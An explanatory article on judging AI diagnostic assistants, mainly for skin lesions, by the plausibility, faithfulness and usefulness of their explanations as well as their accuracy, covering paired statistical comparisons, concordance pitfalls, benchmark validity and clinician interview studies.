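# Judging AI diagnostic assistants by explanation quality as well as accuracy

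## What an AI diagnostic assistant's explanation is and what can be wrong with it

An AI diagnostic assistant is software that proposes one or more diagnoses to a clinician or patient. Some assistants take a single kind of input, such as a mammogram or a photograph of a mole, while others work from a written history, laboratory results or a typed conversation. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, groups the versions built for clinicians with other "clinical decision support systems", which also include software for adjusting drug doses. Members of the public use assistants too, often by sending a photograph of a patch of skin to a search engine.

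Most of the accurate assistants run on neural networks, which turn an image or a text into a diagnosis through a very long chain of arithmetic. Even the developers can't read through that arithmetic and see why one mole was classified as cancer and another was not. Developers therefore add an explanation, meaning anything that appears with the diagnosis to account for it. Without one, few surgeons would operate on the basis of a pathology report that consisted only of "Malignant, confidence: 94%", a hypothetical example from *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026).

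When two assistants are right about equally often, their explanations may determine which one is safer to use. But a persuasive explanation can misdescribe the patient, and even one that describes the patient accurately can be unrelated to how the software reached its answer.

### The forms an explanation takes

A hypothetical patient, a woman of fifty, has a mole on her forearm. It is seven millimetres across, with a notch in one edge and two shades of brown. She photographs it with a ruler beside it for scale and submits the picture to an AI diagnostic assistant. The assistant diagnoses melanoma, a dangerous cancer of the skin's pigment cells, which a biopsy later confirms. The usual alternative diagnosis is a nevus, or ordinary mole. Products differ in what they show besides the word "melanoma".

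The simplest display is an answer, such as melanoma, with a confidence score, say 82%. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, built and compared four versions of a skin assistant, and this was the basic one. The score measures how strongly the model favours its answer. It can be read as an 82% chance of melanoma only if about 82% of the lesions with that score turn out to be melanoma. A model can attach a high score to a wrong answer, so Durak and colleagues keep the score separate from an uncertainty estimate, which developers can obtain by training several models independently and measuring how much their answers to the same photograph vary.

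A heat map colours the photograph according to how much each region contributed to the answer. Grad-CAM, a common method, works backwards from the predicted diagnosis to a late layer of the network that still keeps track of position, and estimates which regions raised the score for that diagnosis. The resulting map is coarse. If it highlights the mole, it shows that the mole affected the prediction, but not whether the notch, the colours or the size did.

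To find similar cases, the software uses the network to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, then looks up the training photographs whose lists are closest to that of the patient's photograph. Xu and colleagues showed three of these, two from people in the patient's skin-tone group and one from the other group. All three had the same label as the prediction. Buyers should ask whether a system limits its examples to the predicted label, because when the prediction is melanoma, the reader sees three melanomas that resemble the mole and none of the harmless moles that may resemble it just as closely.

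Weighted factors are named features, each with a number. For moles, the obvious features come from ABCDE, a checklist dermatologists already use: asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution over time. *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) computes the first three from the image. For asymmetry, the software compares the lesion with its mirror image, adds up the differences between matching pixels and divides by the lesion's area. The border score is the average curvature of the outline, and the colour scores are the standard deviations of hue, saturation and brightness. The software then sorts the scores into five severity grades, so a clinician sees "severe asymmetry" next to a raw score of 11.69.

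An explanation that lists measurements of a lesion, such as its asymmetry, doesn't show how much each feature counted towards the diagnosis. Estimating that takes a different method, such as SHAP, which uses game theory to divide the prediction among the inputs. A display that blurs measurements with contributions leads readers to believe that the diagnosis rested on asymmetry, when the measurement shows only that the mole is asymmetric.

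A written rationale explains a diagnosis in sentences, for example that a lesion on the arm suggests melanoma because its two halves do not match, its lower edge has a notch, and it has two shades of brown. Unlike a heat map, a rationale includes the interpretation, which makes it the easiest form of explanation to read and the easiest to accept without looking at the arm.

Last, the assistant may display a ranked differential diagnosis, a list of possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. Here the list might be melanoma, then dysplastic nevus (a mole with irregular features that is not cancer), then seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless waxy growth). A list alone gives no reasons, and strictly speaking neither does a confidence score. Sources differ on whether these count as explanations. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026) count confidence ratings as explanations,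 while Durak and colleagues hold that an estimate of reliability does not explain why a model made its prediction. The list becomes an explanation in the full sense when it includes reasons for the order. The prompts in *Skin-R1* (2025), which describes a model for skin images, ask for at least one plausible alternative, a comparison of the lesion with it, and the steps that favour the final diagnosis over the alternatives.

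### Who reads it

A dermatologist usually has an opinion about a mole before looking at the screen, and uses the explanation to see where the software's answer differs from that opinion. A general practitioner sees far fewer melanomas and mostly has to decide whether to refer the patient. If the explanation mentions a notched edge, they can check the mole for it and include it in the referral letter.

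Telehealth adds a remote reviewer, a clinician who approves or changes the assistant's proposal hours later. The reviewer has only the photograph and the record. If growth of the mole is part of the rationale, the reviewer cannot immediately ask the patient about it or compare the mole with the others on her back.

Hildt points out that patients need enough understanding to give informed consent, which they can hardly do if their own doctor cannot tell them what the software's answer rests on. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu as saying that clinicians check an explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, whereas people without training may use it to form an opinion in the first place. Experiments with readers would have to show how far this difference changes people's decisions, but it is reason enough to distrust any claim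 that an explanation is "good" if the claim doesn't name an audience.

An explanation can also take too long to understand. Hildt discusses software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, where a dispatcher would have to grasp any explanation instantly. A remote reviewer with forty cases waiting faces similar but less severe time pressure.

### Four properties, and how each fails alone

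Accuracy is how often the diagnosis matches the reference standard, the independent evidence that establishes what the patient had. For the mole, that is the biopsy. The other three properties describe the explanation rather than the diagnosis.

Plausibility is how well the explanation agrees with medical knowledge and the facts of the case. This is stricter than the everyday sense of sounding right, so a rationale that convinces the patient but describes a crust that is not there is implausible. Faithfulness is how well the explanation reflects what caused the system's answer. Usefulness is whether the explanation helps its reader make a better decision.

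Lago and colleagues, four US Food and Drug Administration scientists writing in their own names, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness (which they call fidelity) in a framework for medical imaging. A plausible heat map for pneumonia highlights the areas of lung where a radiologist would expect to find signs of the disease, and evaluators can score it by its overlap with what experts have marked. Fidelity is how well the explanation matches the model, and evaluators test it by altering the model or the image to see what changes. The framework also includes consistency, meaning that small changes to the input should not produce a very different explanation, and usefulness, which covers relevance to the clinical task and ease of interpretation. Usefulness comes last because it requires clinicians, whereas evaluators can check the other three criteria on stored images.

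For example, a flawed classifier might separate sick from healthy patients using patient information in the background of the image. An explanation map that highlights the background is faithful, because the classifier used the background, but implausible, because the tumour is somewhere else. *CAMEO* (2026), which deals with skin classifiers, notes that such a map comes from the model and so inherits whatever the model has learned, including its biases.

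Dermatologists mark lesions for biopsy in blue or purple ink, so in photograph collections the ink tends to appear beside suspicious lesions. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a model that treated the ink as a sign of malignancy. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a melanoma classifier with a component that responds to measurement scales. If a classifier like that were given the forearm photograph, an accurate heat map would highlight the ruler. The diagnosis would still be correct, and the heat map would be useful because a reader who saw the ruler highlighted would know to set the diagnosis aside and examine the mole.

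A correct diagnosis can also come with a false reason. For example, an assistant might correctly diagnose melanoma but cite ulceration when the patient's skin is unbroken. Ulceration is a valid reason for concern when it is present, and a sample report by Zheng and colleagues lists it as a sign of high risk. If the false reason were copied into a referral letter, the patient's cancer would look worse than it is. The case would still be scored as a correct diagnosis.

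An explanation can be unfaithful even when the reasons it gives are sound. The rationale cites the mismatched halves, the notch and the two browns, which are all present and all good reasons to suspect melanoma, but the classifier responded to the ruler. The patient gets her biopsy and nobody notices the error. The harm falls on a later patient, whose melanoma has no ruler beside it and whose assistant returns "nevus" with equally fluent reasons. Durak and colleagues consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation more worrying than a faithful but implausible one, because a reader cannot distinguish it by inspection from an explanation that is both plausible and faithful. They are right, and so examining explanations, however closely, cannot establish their faithfulness.

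An assistant can also give a wrong answer with a good explanation. A second patient has a dysplastic nevus, and the assistant's answer is melanoma. It lists asymmetry and uneven colour as factors. The mole has both features, and both led to the answer. A dermatologist who reads the list can see why the assistant answered melanoma, knows that harmless irregular moles share those features, and can weigh the answer accordingly.

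An explanation is not useful to someone who cannot act on it, even if the reason it gives is sound. "Mean border curvature 2.71" may be correct, relevant and faithful, but it means nothing to the woman with the mole and little more to a general practitioner without a reference range. Lago and colleagues also note that an explanation can be clinically relevant and still be too hard to interpret.

### Reasons written by a second model

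The most informative question to ask a vendor about a written rationale is which model wrote it. In the skin assistant that Xu and colleagues built, one network classified the photograph. The researchers then gave the photograph and the label, whether right or wrong, to GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, and asked it to explain the diagnosis. GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's workings, so its text was a justification for a diagnosis it had been given. The prompt told it to list only criteria it was certain of, and the researchers acknowledge that their wording may have encouraged a confident tone.

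Explanations that use a second model are common, and not all of them are this detached. Hildt describes the general approach, in which a second model approximates the one that nobody can read. LIME, a widely used method, hides parts of the image, records how the original model's answer changes, and fits a simple model to those changes. The approximation may be poor, but LIME does at least probe the model that made the diagnosis. Zheng and colleagues' system falls somewhere in between. A language model, DeepSeek, writes the report from the measured asymmetry, border and colour grades and from descriptive phrases that another model matched to the image. The classifier uses image features trained to line up with those same measurements. The language model and the classifier therefore share some source material, although the language model still does not make the diagnosis.

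*Skin-R1* instead uses one model to produce both the reasons and the diagnosis. This avoids a mismatch between two models, but it does not guarantee that the stated reasons led to the diagnosis. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that training pushes language models to give explanations that people find plausible, and Durak and colleagues warn that such explanations may be rationalisations after the fact.

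### Assistants A and B

In a hypothetical example, a telehealth service must choose between two AI diagnostic assistants. Patients send photographs and a short history through an app. General practitioners review the software's proposals later the same day, and a dermatologist takes the doubtful cases. The patient then receives a message that can include the explanation.

Assistant A displays one diagnosis, a confidence score and a short, fluent rationale. A separate language model writes the rationale after receiving the photograph and the classifier's answer. Assistant B displays three ranked diagnoses, a heat map and a list of weighted factors, all computed from the model that made the diagnosis. Its factor names are technical and its layout is plain. The two vendors quote nearly the same top-1 accuracy (the share of cases in which the first diagnosis listed is correct), but each measured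 it on its own set of cases.

Products A and B both rank melanoma first for the forearm mole. A's rationale mentions the asymmetry, the notch and the two colours, and practitioners who try both products prefer it to B's heat map, which covers the mole and extends onto the ruler. A's screen would not show whether its classifier had also responded to the ruler.

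## Checking whether accuracy separates the systems

The accuracy figures for A and B come from different sets of cases, so they cannot show that the two assistants are equally accurate. If A's vendor used textbook melanomas and B's vendor used the doubtful moles that general practitioners refer to a dermatologist, then 90% is a far better result for B than for A. To compare their accuracy, the telehealth service has to run both assistants on the same cases.

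### Two assistants on the same 200 cases

Suppose the service collects photographs of 200 skin lesions, one per patient, each with a settled diagnosis, and submits them all to both assistants. A's first diagnosis is right in 180 cases (90%) and B's in 176 (88%).

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 166 | 14 | 180 |
| A wrong | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 176 | 24 | 200 |

The 166 cases that both assistants got right and the 10 that both got wrong don't show which one is more accurate. The comparison depends on the other 24, of which A alone got 14 right and B alone got 10 right.

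McNemar's test (1947) treats each of those 24 cases as a fair coin toss, equally likely to go to A or B if the assistants are equally accurate. Under that assumption, the chance of A winning 14 or more is about 0.27. The test doubles this figure to include equally uneven splits in B's favour, which gives a p-value of about 0.54. Two equally accurate assistants would therefore produce a split at least this uneven more than half the time. One assistant would have had to win at least 18 of the 24 cases for the p-value to fall below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

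A's two-point lead might still be real. The number of cases needed to confirm it is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / g²

where d is the share of cases on which the assistants disagree (24 of 200, or 0.12) and g is the gap (0.02). The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk, counting both directions, of declaring a gap that does not exist, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The answer is about 2,350 cases, nearly twelve times what the service has. Testing each assistant on a separate set would take about 3,800 cases per assistant, because chance differences in difficulty between the sets add noise. Few buyers will ever have 2,350 lesions with settled diagnoses, so a lead of two points is usually one they cannot confirm.

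The arithmetic assumes 200 independent cases, so five photographs of one mole can't be counted as five cases. Software built on a language model may also give different answers to the same case if it is submitted twice. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) has a design worth copying. It tested 28 systems on the same 1,273 questions from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing questions, and ran 13 of the systems two more times to see how repeatable their answers were.

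### No difference found, or no difference that matters

A p-value of 0.54 does not show that A and B are equally accurate. With 200 cases, the test would miss a true two-point gap about nine times in ten. The 95% confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well, from a 2.8-point lead for B to a 6.8-point lead for A. A may be right for about seven more patients in every hundred, which is a lot of accuracy to give up for a better explanation.

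To show a tie, the service has to choose an equivalence margin, the largest gap it would ignore, before it sees any results. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests at the 5% level, amounts to checking whether a 90% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy fits inside the margin. For A and B, that interval runs from a 2.0-point lead for B to a 6.0-point lead for A. If the margin is five points, the interval does not fit, so the service has shown neither a difference nor equivalence.

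More cases would help, and the number needed depends heavily on the equivalence margin. If the assistants are equally accurate and disagree on 12% of cases, about 410 cases give an 80% chance of showing equivalence within five percentage points. The same chance of showing equivalence within two points requires about 2,570 cases.

Choosing the margin takes judgment. For a service that receives 10,000 photographs a year, a five-point margin means tolerating up to 500 more wrong first diagnoses annually. That might be reasonable if a clinician reviews every case and the better explanation helps them catch errors, which the service would have to test. It is hard to defend if the diagnosis goes straight to the patient. A service that already prefers B's explanations can test only whether B is worse than A by less than the margin, which statisticians call non-inferiority. With a five-point margin,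 B fails that test too, because A's lead could be as large as six points.

### Agreement with clinicians is not accuracy

This counting requires a reference standard, such as a biopsy. Doctors seldom biopsy moles that look harmless, so a test set of biopsied lesions leaves out most of what patients will photograph. The service could add lesions that a dermatologist re-examined months later and found unchanged.

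Vendors often report an easier measure, concordance, which is how often clinicians agreed with the software. The largest example comes from K Health, a company with a virtual primary care practice in 48 US states. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Virtual Primary Care*, Zeltzer, Herzog and colleagues (2023) analysed 102,059 of its visits. Before each visit, an automated chat asked the patient about 25 questions and produced a ranked list of up to five diagnoses. The clinician read the list, interviewed the patient by text or video, and recorded a final diagnosis. The list included that diagnosis in 84.2% of visits and ranked it first in 60.9%. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mayo study* reported the result as AI being "on par with physicians".

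The 84.2% concordance rate doesn't establish the software's accuracy, because the clinicians saw its list before they decided. Some of the agreement may come from clinicians following the software, and nobody can tell how much from the visits alone. A's fluent rationale could lead clinicians to agree more often than B's heat map does, and a buyer comparing concordance rates would then mistake the effect of A's prose for a more accurate classifier.

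To address this problem, Zeltzer and colleagues, most of whom K Health employed or paid, had three clinicians review 220 of the cases. These reviewers read the chat interview but saw neither the software's list nor the treating clinician's diagnosis. All three chose the same diagnosis in 128 cases, and the software's list included it every time. The software ranked it first in 75.8% of those cases, and the treating clinician had chosen it in 74.2%. This is fair evidence that the treating clinicians were not simply copying the software. The software did worse in the 73 cases where the reviewers split two to one, ranking the majority's diagnosis first in 43.8%, against 57.5% for the treating clinician. The reviewers also relied on the software's interview, so they never learned of symptoms it didn't ask about.

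K Health's software can also reach high concordance because the company retrains it on diagnoses from its own clinicians. Agreement on six conditions rose from 96.6% to 98.0% after one round of retraining. The software may have become more accurate, or just better at predicting what K Health's clinicians write down.

Concordance can also make a system look worse than it is. The systematic review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 461 virtual urgent care visits in which the AI and the physician agreed only 56.8% of the time. Independent reviewers rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' in 67.1%. The ten-point lead is weak evidence that the AI did better, because the reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI and the study excluded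 cases in which the AI had low confidence. The result still shows that disagreeing with a physician is not the same as being wrong. Clinicians also disagree when no software is involved. In *Assessment of Clinician Diagnostic Concordance With Video Telemedicine*, a 2020 Mayo Clinic study, video and in-person diagnoses matched in 86.9% of 2,393 visits and in 81.3% of the primary care visits.

### Which answers count as right, and which errors count most

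The K Health figures also show that the same software, with the same patients, scores 60.9% on top-1 accuracy and 84.2% on top-k. A displays one diagnosis and B displays three, so comparing A's top-1 figure with B's top-3 figure gives B three attempts at each case. A's classifier very likely computes a score for every diagnosis it covers, so the service can ask the vendor for the second and third. If the vendor can't supply them, the service should compare first diagnoses only.

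Top-1 accuracy suits a patient who will act on the first diagnosis listed, and top-3 suits a dermatologist who wants a reminder of what else to consider. Any scoring that rewards each correct item favors longer lists. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd makes this complaint about a much-discussed comparison of a language model with doctors: "An AI that lists everything earns most of the points."

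Accuracy also counts every error equally. Suppose that 40 of the service's 200 lesions are melanomas. A's 20 errors are 9 missed melanomas and 11 false alarms, which are harmless lesions labelled melanoma. B's 24 errors are 4 missed melanomas and 20 false alarms. A is more accurate, but it finds only 31 of the 40 melanomas, while B finds 36. If the service treats one missed melanoma as ten times as bad as a false alarm, A's errors add up to 101 and B's to 60. B's total is lower whenever a missed melanoma counts as more than 1.8 false alarms, and few dermatologists would set the weight as low as 1.8.

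Real systems can have this kind of profile. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes a test in which models met 80% to 90% of the minor criteria on a scoring checklist but only 32.4% to 41.7% of the criteria that clinicians had marked as essential for safety. An unweighted average would have hidden this gap. The test had only five scenarios, so the exact percentages will not carry over to other settings.

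### Which patients are in the test

K Health's clinicians chose a diagnosis from the software's list in 98.9% of bladder infections and 42.4% of dermatitis cases. Bladder infections made up a fifth of all visits, so a practice that mostly saw rashes would get a much lower overall figure from the same software. Sicker patients lower it further. *Longitudinal Changes in Diagnostic Accuracy of a Differential Diagnosis List* covers an older symptom checker at a Japanese hospital. The checker listed the final diagnosis among its top ten for 45.1% of 381 patients who were later admitted, and for fewer than 30% of those with uncommon diseases or atypical symptoms.

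Differences in case mix can also look like differences in accuracy between groups of patients. Agreement in the K Health visits was 9.2 points higher for women than for men, but the gap disappeared once the researchers compared patients with the same diagnosis. Agreement for Black and Hispanic patients was about three points lower than for white patients before that adjustment and about one point lower after it.

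Skin tone deserves its own count when the input is a photograph. An assistant whose developers trained it mostly on pale skin may do badly on dark skin, and an overall tie can conceal this. The 200 cases could break down as follows:

| Patients | Cases | A right | B right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 170 | 160 (94%) | 150 (88%) |
| Darker skin | 30 | 20 (67%) | 26 (87%) |

A is still right on 180 of the 200 cases and B on 176. But if half of the service's own patients had darker skin, A would be right about 80% of the time and B about 87%, a seven-point lead for B. Thirty darker-skinned patients are too few to be confident of this lead. The systems disagreed on ten of them, and although B was right on eight, the p-value is only 0.11. The service should collect extra cases from any group that has few in the test set. It should also choose the groups in advance, because dividing 200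 cases in enough ways will produce a difference by chance.

### Exam scores and real records

Many vendors of text-based assistants quote scores on medical exams. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, checked whether such scores predict performance on real patients. They took MedQA questions whose answer was a drug or a diagnosis. For each question, they found ten physician notes from a large academic medical centre in which the physician's plan included the same drug or diagnosis. They tested seven models on the questions and the notes.

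Llama 3 came sixth of the seven on the exam, with 54%, and first on the notes, with 48%. GPT-4 scored 71% on the exam and 28% on the notes. A buyer who chose between the two by exam score would have picked the model that did 20 points worse on patients' records. GPT-4 was also hardly more accurate on notes matching the exam questions it had answered correctly (29%) than on notes overall (28%).

The reversal is partly an artefact. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, and exam questions were matched to patients only loosely, by having the same answer. The physician's own plan also served as the correct answer, so the "real-world accuracy" is a form of concordance, although these physicians had not seen the models' output. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and buyers would no longer choose them, but the gap between exams and records has persisted. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores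 high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) covers BRIDGE, a benchmark that Mass General Brigham built from health records, case reports and consultations. Top models that score about 92 on medical exams reach 44.8% on BRIDGE.

Exams also no longer separate the best models from one another. In September 2026, Darwin, a model from OpenEvidence, became the first to score 100% on MedQA (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). That same month, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions. Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna tied at 94.7% on MedQA and at 83.8% on MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams. They were four questions apart on 303 questions written for US board preparation. The exams still separate large models from small ones, which trailed by 8.7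 points on average.

Nananukul and Kejriwal then removed the answer choices and made the models write their own answers. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the two models with specialist medical training fell the most. The lower figure is more relevant because clinicians don't get a list of four options when they see a patient. Nananukul and Kejriwal also tested for memorisation by showing the models only the answer choices and asking them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four, but they were just as accurate on the questions they could not reconstruct, so memorisation alone does not explain the high scores.

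Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, compared 61 models on 30 benchmarks and found several on which even the best models had room to improve. The hardest automatically checkable benchmark was MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, with an average score of about 24%. The newest OpenAI model they tested was GPT-5.2, so scores have probably risen since. A very hard test can also fail to separate systems because they all do badly. On MedXpertQA, the largest downloadable models scored about 29% and the smallest about 15%, while on an easier test of medical coding the gap was 53 points. Rankings also changed with the type of task. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the checkable benchmarks but eighth of twelve on the open-ended ones, which other language models graded.

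Health conversations scored with physicians' rubrics may be becoming less useful for separating the systems, as exams have. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, the free model GPT-5.5 Instant performs about as well as the company's frontier models on its combined health evaluations.

### How much the system must find out for itself

An exam question contains every fact needed to answer it, but a patient with a mole may not mention that it has grown unless asked. In *ClinDEF* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models questioned a simulated patient and ordered tests before giving a diagnosis, with a limit of 15 turns. Their accuracy ranged from 48% to 73%.

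*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases in which they had to request information one item at a time. The best model scored 68.1% overall. Models that requested more of the available information tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.69). The share requested fell from 57% in the first two rounds to 26% in the last, when the genetic results that determine treatment became available. Two assistants that tie on complete case files may therefore differ widely in accuracy when they have to ask for the information.

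Giving everyone more information can also erase a gap. In the comparison that allenlimd criticises, the model beat two attending physicians at emergency triage, with 67% against 50% to 55%, but its lead was no longer statistically significant once everyone had the full workup. A test that forbids questions may also penalise a system built to ask them. Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, recounts a dispute over a study whose headline finding was that ChatGPT Health underestimated 52% of emergencies. A member of OpenAI's health team objected that the researchers had barred the model from asking follow-up questions, and that about 85% of the misses came from a single scenario. OpenAI has an interest in the matter, but outsiders can check both objections against the study's published data. If the second is right, the misses amount to little more than one independent failure.

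If B's app asks whether the mole has changed and A's does not, giving both assistants the same finished file removes an advantage B would have in practice. The service can keep the comparison paired by sending the same patients, or actors with the same script, through both apps from the first screen.

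## Setting out what clinicians and patients need from an explanation

Suppose the telehealth service sends the same patients through both apps and finds A and B about equally accurate. The choice then depends largely on their explanations. The practitioners who tried both preferred A's, but a general preference is hard to check, and either vendor can call its explanations clear and transparent. The service therefore needs requirements specific enough that a product could fail to meet them.

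A testable requirement specifies who reads the explanation, what they have to decide, what must appear on the screen and how often it must appear. For example, a general practitioner reviewing a mole that the assistant has labelled a nevus might need to know why it isn't something dangerous. The explanation would then have to name the most serious plausible alternative and the finding against it, such as "melanoma less likely: even colour, smooth border". To test this, the service could collect 60 lesions that the assistant labelled harmless and ask a dermatologist whether each explanation names the right alternative and whether the photograph shows the finding. Even if all 60 explanations passed, the true failure rate could still be about 5%, by the rule of thumb that divides three by the number of cases.

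A fails this requirement because it displays only one diagnosis. B may list melanoma among its three diagnoses, but it also fails because it gives no finding against melanoma. Vendors can often add a missing line before the sale, so it helps to write requirements early. The service should also set the pass mark before it sees any output, or its staff may choose whatever mark their favourite product reaches.

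The people who will read the explanations should say what they need from them. Researchers have interviewed small groups of clinicians in several countries, mostly about software that predicts deterioration or recommends treatment. Only some of this software makes diagnoses, so the findings are a starting point for the service's own interviews.

### Reasons a clinician can act on

*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use the software's output in their work, while the experts focused on technical characteristics and performance metrics. B's screen, with its technical factor names, looks as if it was designed by an AI expert for other AI experts.

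Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses working in intensive care in Australia about a tool that gives up to eight hours' warning that a patient is deteriorating. The staff valued explanations that were clear, plausible and actionable. Ten of the 14 wanted information such as trends in blood pressure or breathing rate rather than routine facts like length of stay. One senior nurse pointed out that everyone already knows long stays bring complications. Seven asked for explanations to be short and optional, and six wanted to see how certain the prediction was.

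Six of them also said that the need for reasons grows with the difficulty of the case. A nurse said that software that assigns a bed needs little explanation, unlike software that has to distinguish pneumonia from chronic lung disease. Diagnostic assistants are among the tools from which clinicians most want reasons.

Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed a prototype to 16 staff who provide HIV care in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers. It displayed a patient's risk of viral failure, when treatment no longer suppresses the virus, and the factors behind that risk. One participant could already judge the risk from the patient's viral load and said, "I need something to intervene on." They wanted the risk broken down by cause, so that a patient whose risk came partly from homelessness could get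 help from a social worker. Another participant had no interest in the breakdown. A service can satisfy both by showing the main reason on the first screen and the breakdown after a tap.

The staff also wanted dates. The prototype numbered a patient's visits instead of dating them, and one participant worried that a drug-use entry marked 2022 might really describe 2020. Dates could matter for the forearm mole too, since "no change in size" is worthless as reassurance if it comes from a three-year-old note.

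### Reasons when the software disagrees

One of the HIV clinicians said they would open an explanation if the software predicted high risk and they would have said moderate or low. If the two assessments matched, they probably wouldn't. Wu and colleagues found this pattern more widely among the participants, who wanted more transparency when the prediction differed from their own.

For *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* (2025), Cooper, Haroon and colleagues interviewed 20 general practitioners, nurses, pharmacists and geriatricians in the United Kingdom about patients with several long-term conditions. Most of the interviewees worked through the case of Janet, a hypothetical patient who needs an antidepressant that will not interact badly with her other medicines. Nine of the 20 said that seeing the reasons for a recommendation would make them more confident in it,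 especially if it was unfamiliar. One general practitioner wanted to see the risk of bleeding on one drug compared with the risk of weight gain or higher blood pressure on another, because they would need to discuss the same trade-off with Janet. Eleven said they would be comfortable trusting a suggestion that matched usual practice.

With these habits, if a practitioner mistakes a melanoma for a nevus and the assistant agrees, nobody opens the explanation, even though this is when a reason to doubt would matter most. The line about the dangerous alternative should therefore always be visible, even if the rest of the explanation is optional.

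Doctors already reason by exclusion when no single finding settles a diagnosis. Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) used such a case to survey eight doctors in neurology and epilepsy for *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*. A patient has briefly lost consciousness, and the cause may be an epileptic seizure, a faint or a psychogenic seizure, which resembles epilepsy but has a psychological origin. The researchers wrote templates for three kinds of explanation. The first lists two features that support the diagnosis. The second, a counterfactual, names two features that would have pointed to another diagnosis had they been different. The third gives two features that rule out each alternative.

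The researchers' software picked the features that had most influenced the prediction, but they replaced any that medical experts had not listed as relevant to the diagnosis with less influential ones from the list. This makes the explanation more plausible but less faithful to what influenced the prediction, which is a risk for buyers because a vendor could do the same.

An explanation can also show the evidence against an answer beside the evidence for it. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) watched five psychologists at a Danish online clinic use software that predicts which of four treatments suits a patient (*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*). The screen showed the factors for and against each prediction and a plot of the model's uncertainty. The psychologists found this similar to their own reasoning. Even so, they would rely on the software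 only for low-risk work, such as screening before an interview, and only with safeguards such as a flag for suicide risk. B already computes weighted factors, so its vendor could probably split them into "for" and "against" with little work.

### What readers misread

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, compared three kinds of explanation for one prediction. They interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a patient at high risk of decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure. The participants saw a SHAP bar chart of weighted laboratory values, a table of counterfactual values that would have changed the prediction, and a rule based on two values. Twelve of the 15 ranked the bar chart first. Its mean rank was 1.26, compared with 2.20 for the counterfactuals and 2.53 for the rule, which ten participants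 found too simple to add anything.

The participants' mistakes are more useful to a buyer than the ranking. Six participants misread the three rows of the counterfactual table as measurements over time, but each row was a separate hypothetical patient state. Others objected to the values. One scenario included a sodium level of 155, which a cardiologist called "incompatible with life". That overstates the danger, but 155 is well above the normal range of about 135 to 145, and doctors would not normally aim for it. The same cardiologist feared that a reader might transfuse blood because the table showed a lower risk with more haemoglobin. The table shows how the model's risk estimate changes with its inputs, but a reader can easily mistake it for treatment advice.

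Even with the popular bar chart, some participants did not know what a SHAP value was until the interviewer explained it, and some wanted normal ranges beside the measurements. A brief introduction cleared up most of the confusion, so the service should test explanations on readers with the same amount of training its staff will get.

### When two methods give different reasons

Two explanation methods can disagree about a single prediction even when both work correctly. For example, a warning tool might put a patient's risk at 80% if heart rate or breathing rate is high, and at 10% if neither is. A patient arrives with both high. One simple method removes each factor in turn and records how far the risk falls. Removing either one leaves the risk at 80%, because the other is still high, so the method gives each factor a contribution of zero.

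SHAP adds the factors in every possible order and averages the results. Whichever factor comes first raises the risk by 70 points, and the other then adds nothing, so SHAP gives each 35 points. SHAP divides the rise in risk among the factors, whereas the simpler method measures whether removing one factor would change the answer. A clinician who saw the two results side by side without labels would reasonably conclude that one was wrong.

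Rahman and colleagues tested how clinicians react to conflicting explanations. For one patient, they displayed the three main factors from each of two methods. The top factor from one method was the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, but the other method's list did not include that sign. For a second patient, both lists included it but at different ranks. The clinicians were mostly unconcerned. They said they would go and assess the patient anyway, and some remarked that different evidence often leads doctors to the same conclusion. Six of the 14 trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations.

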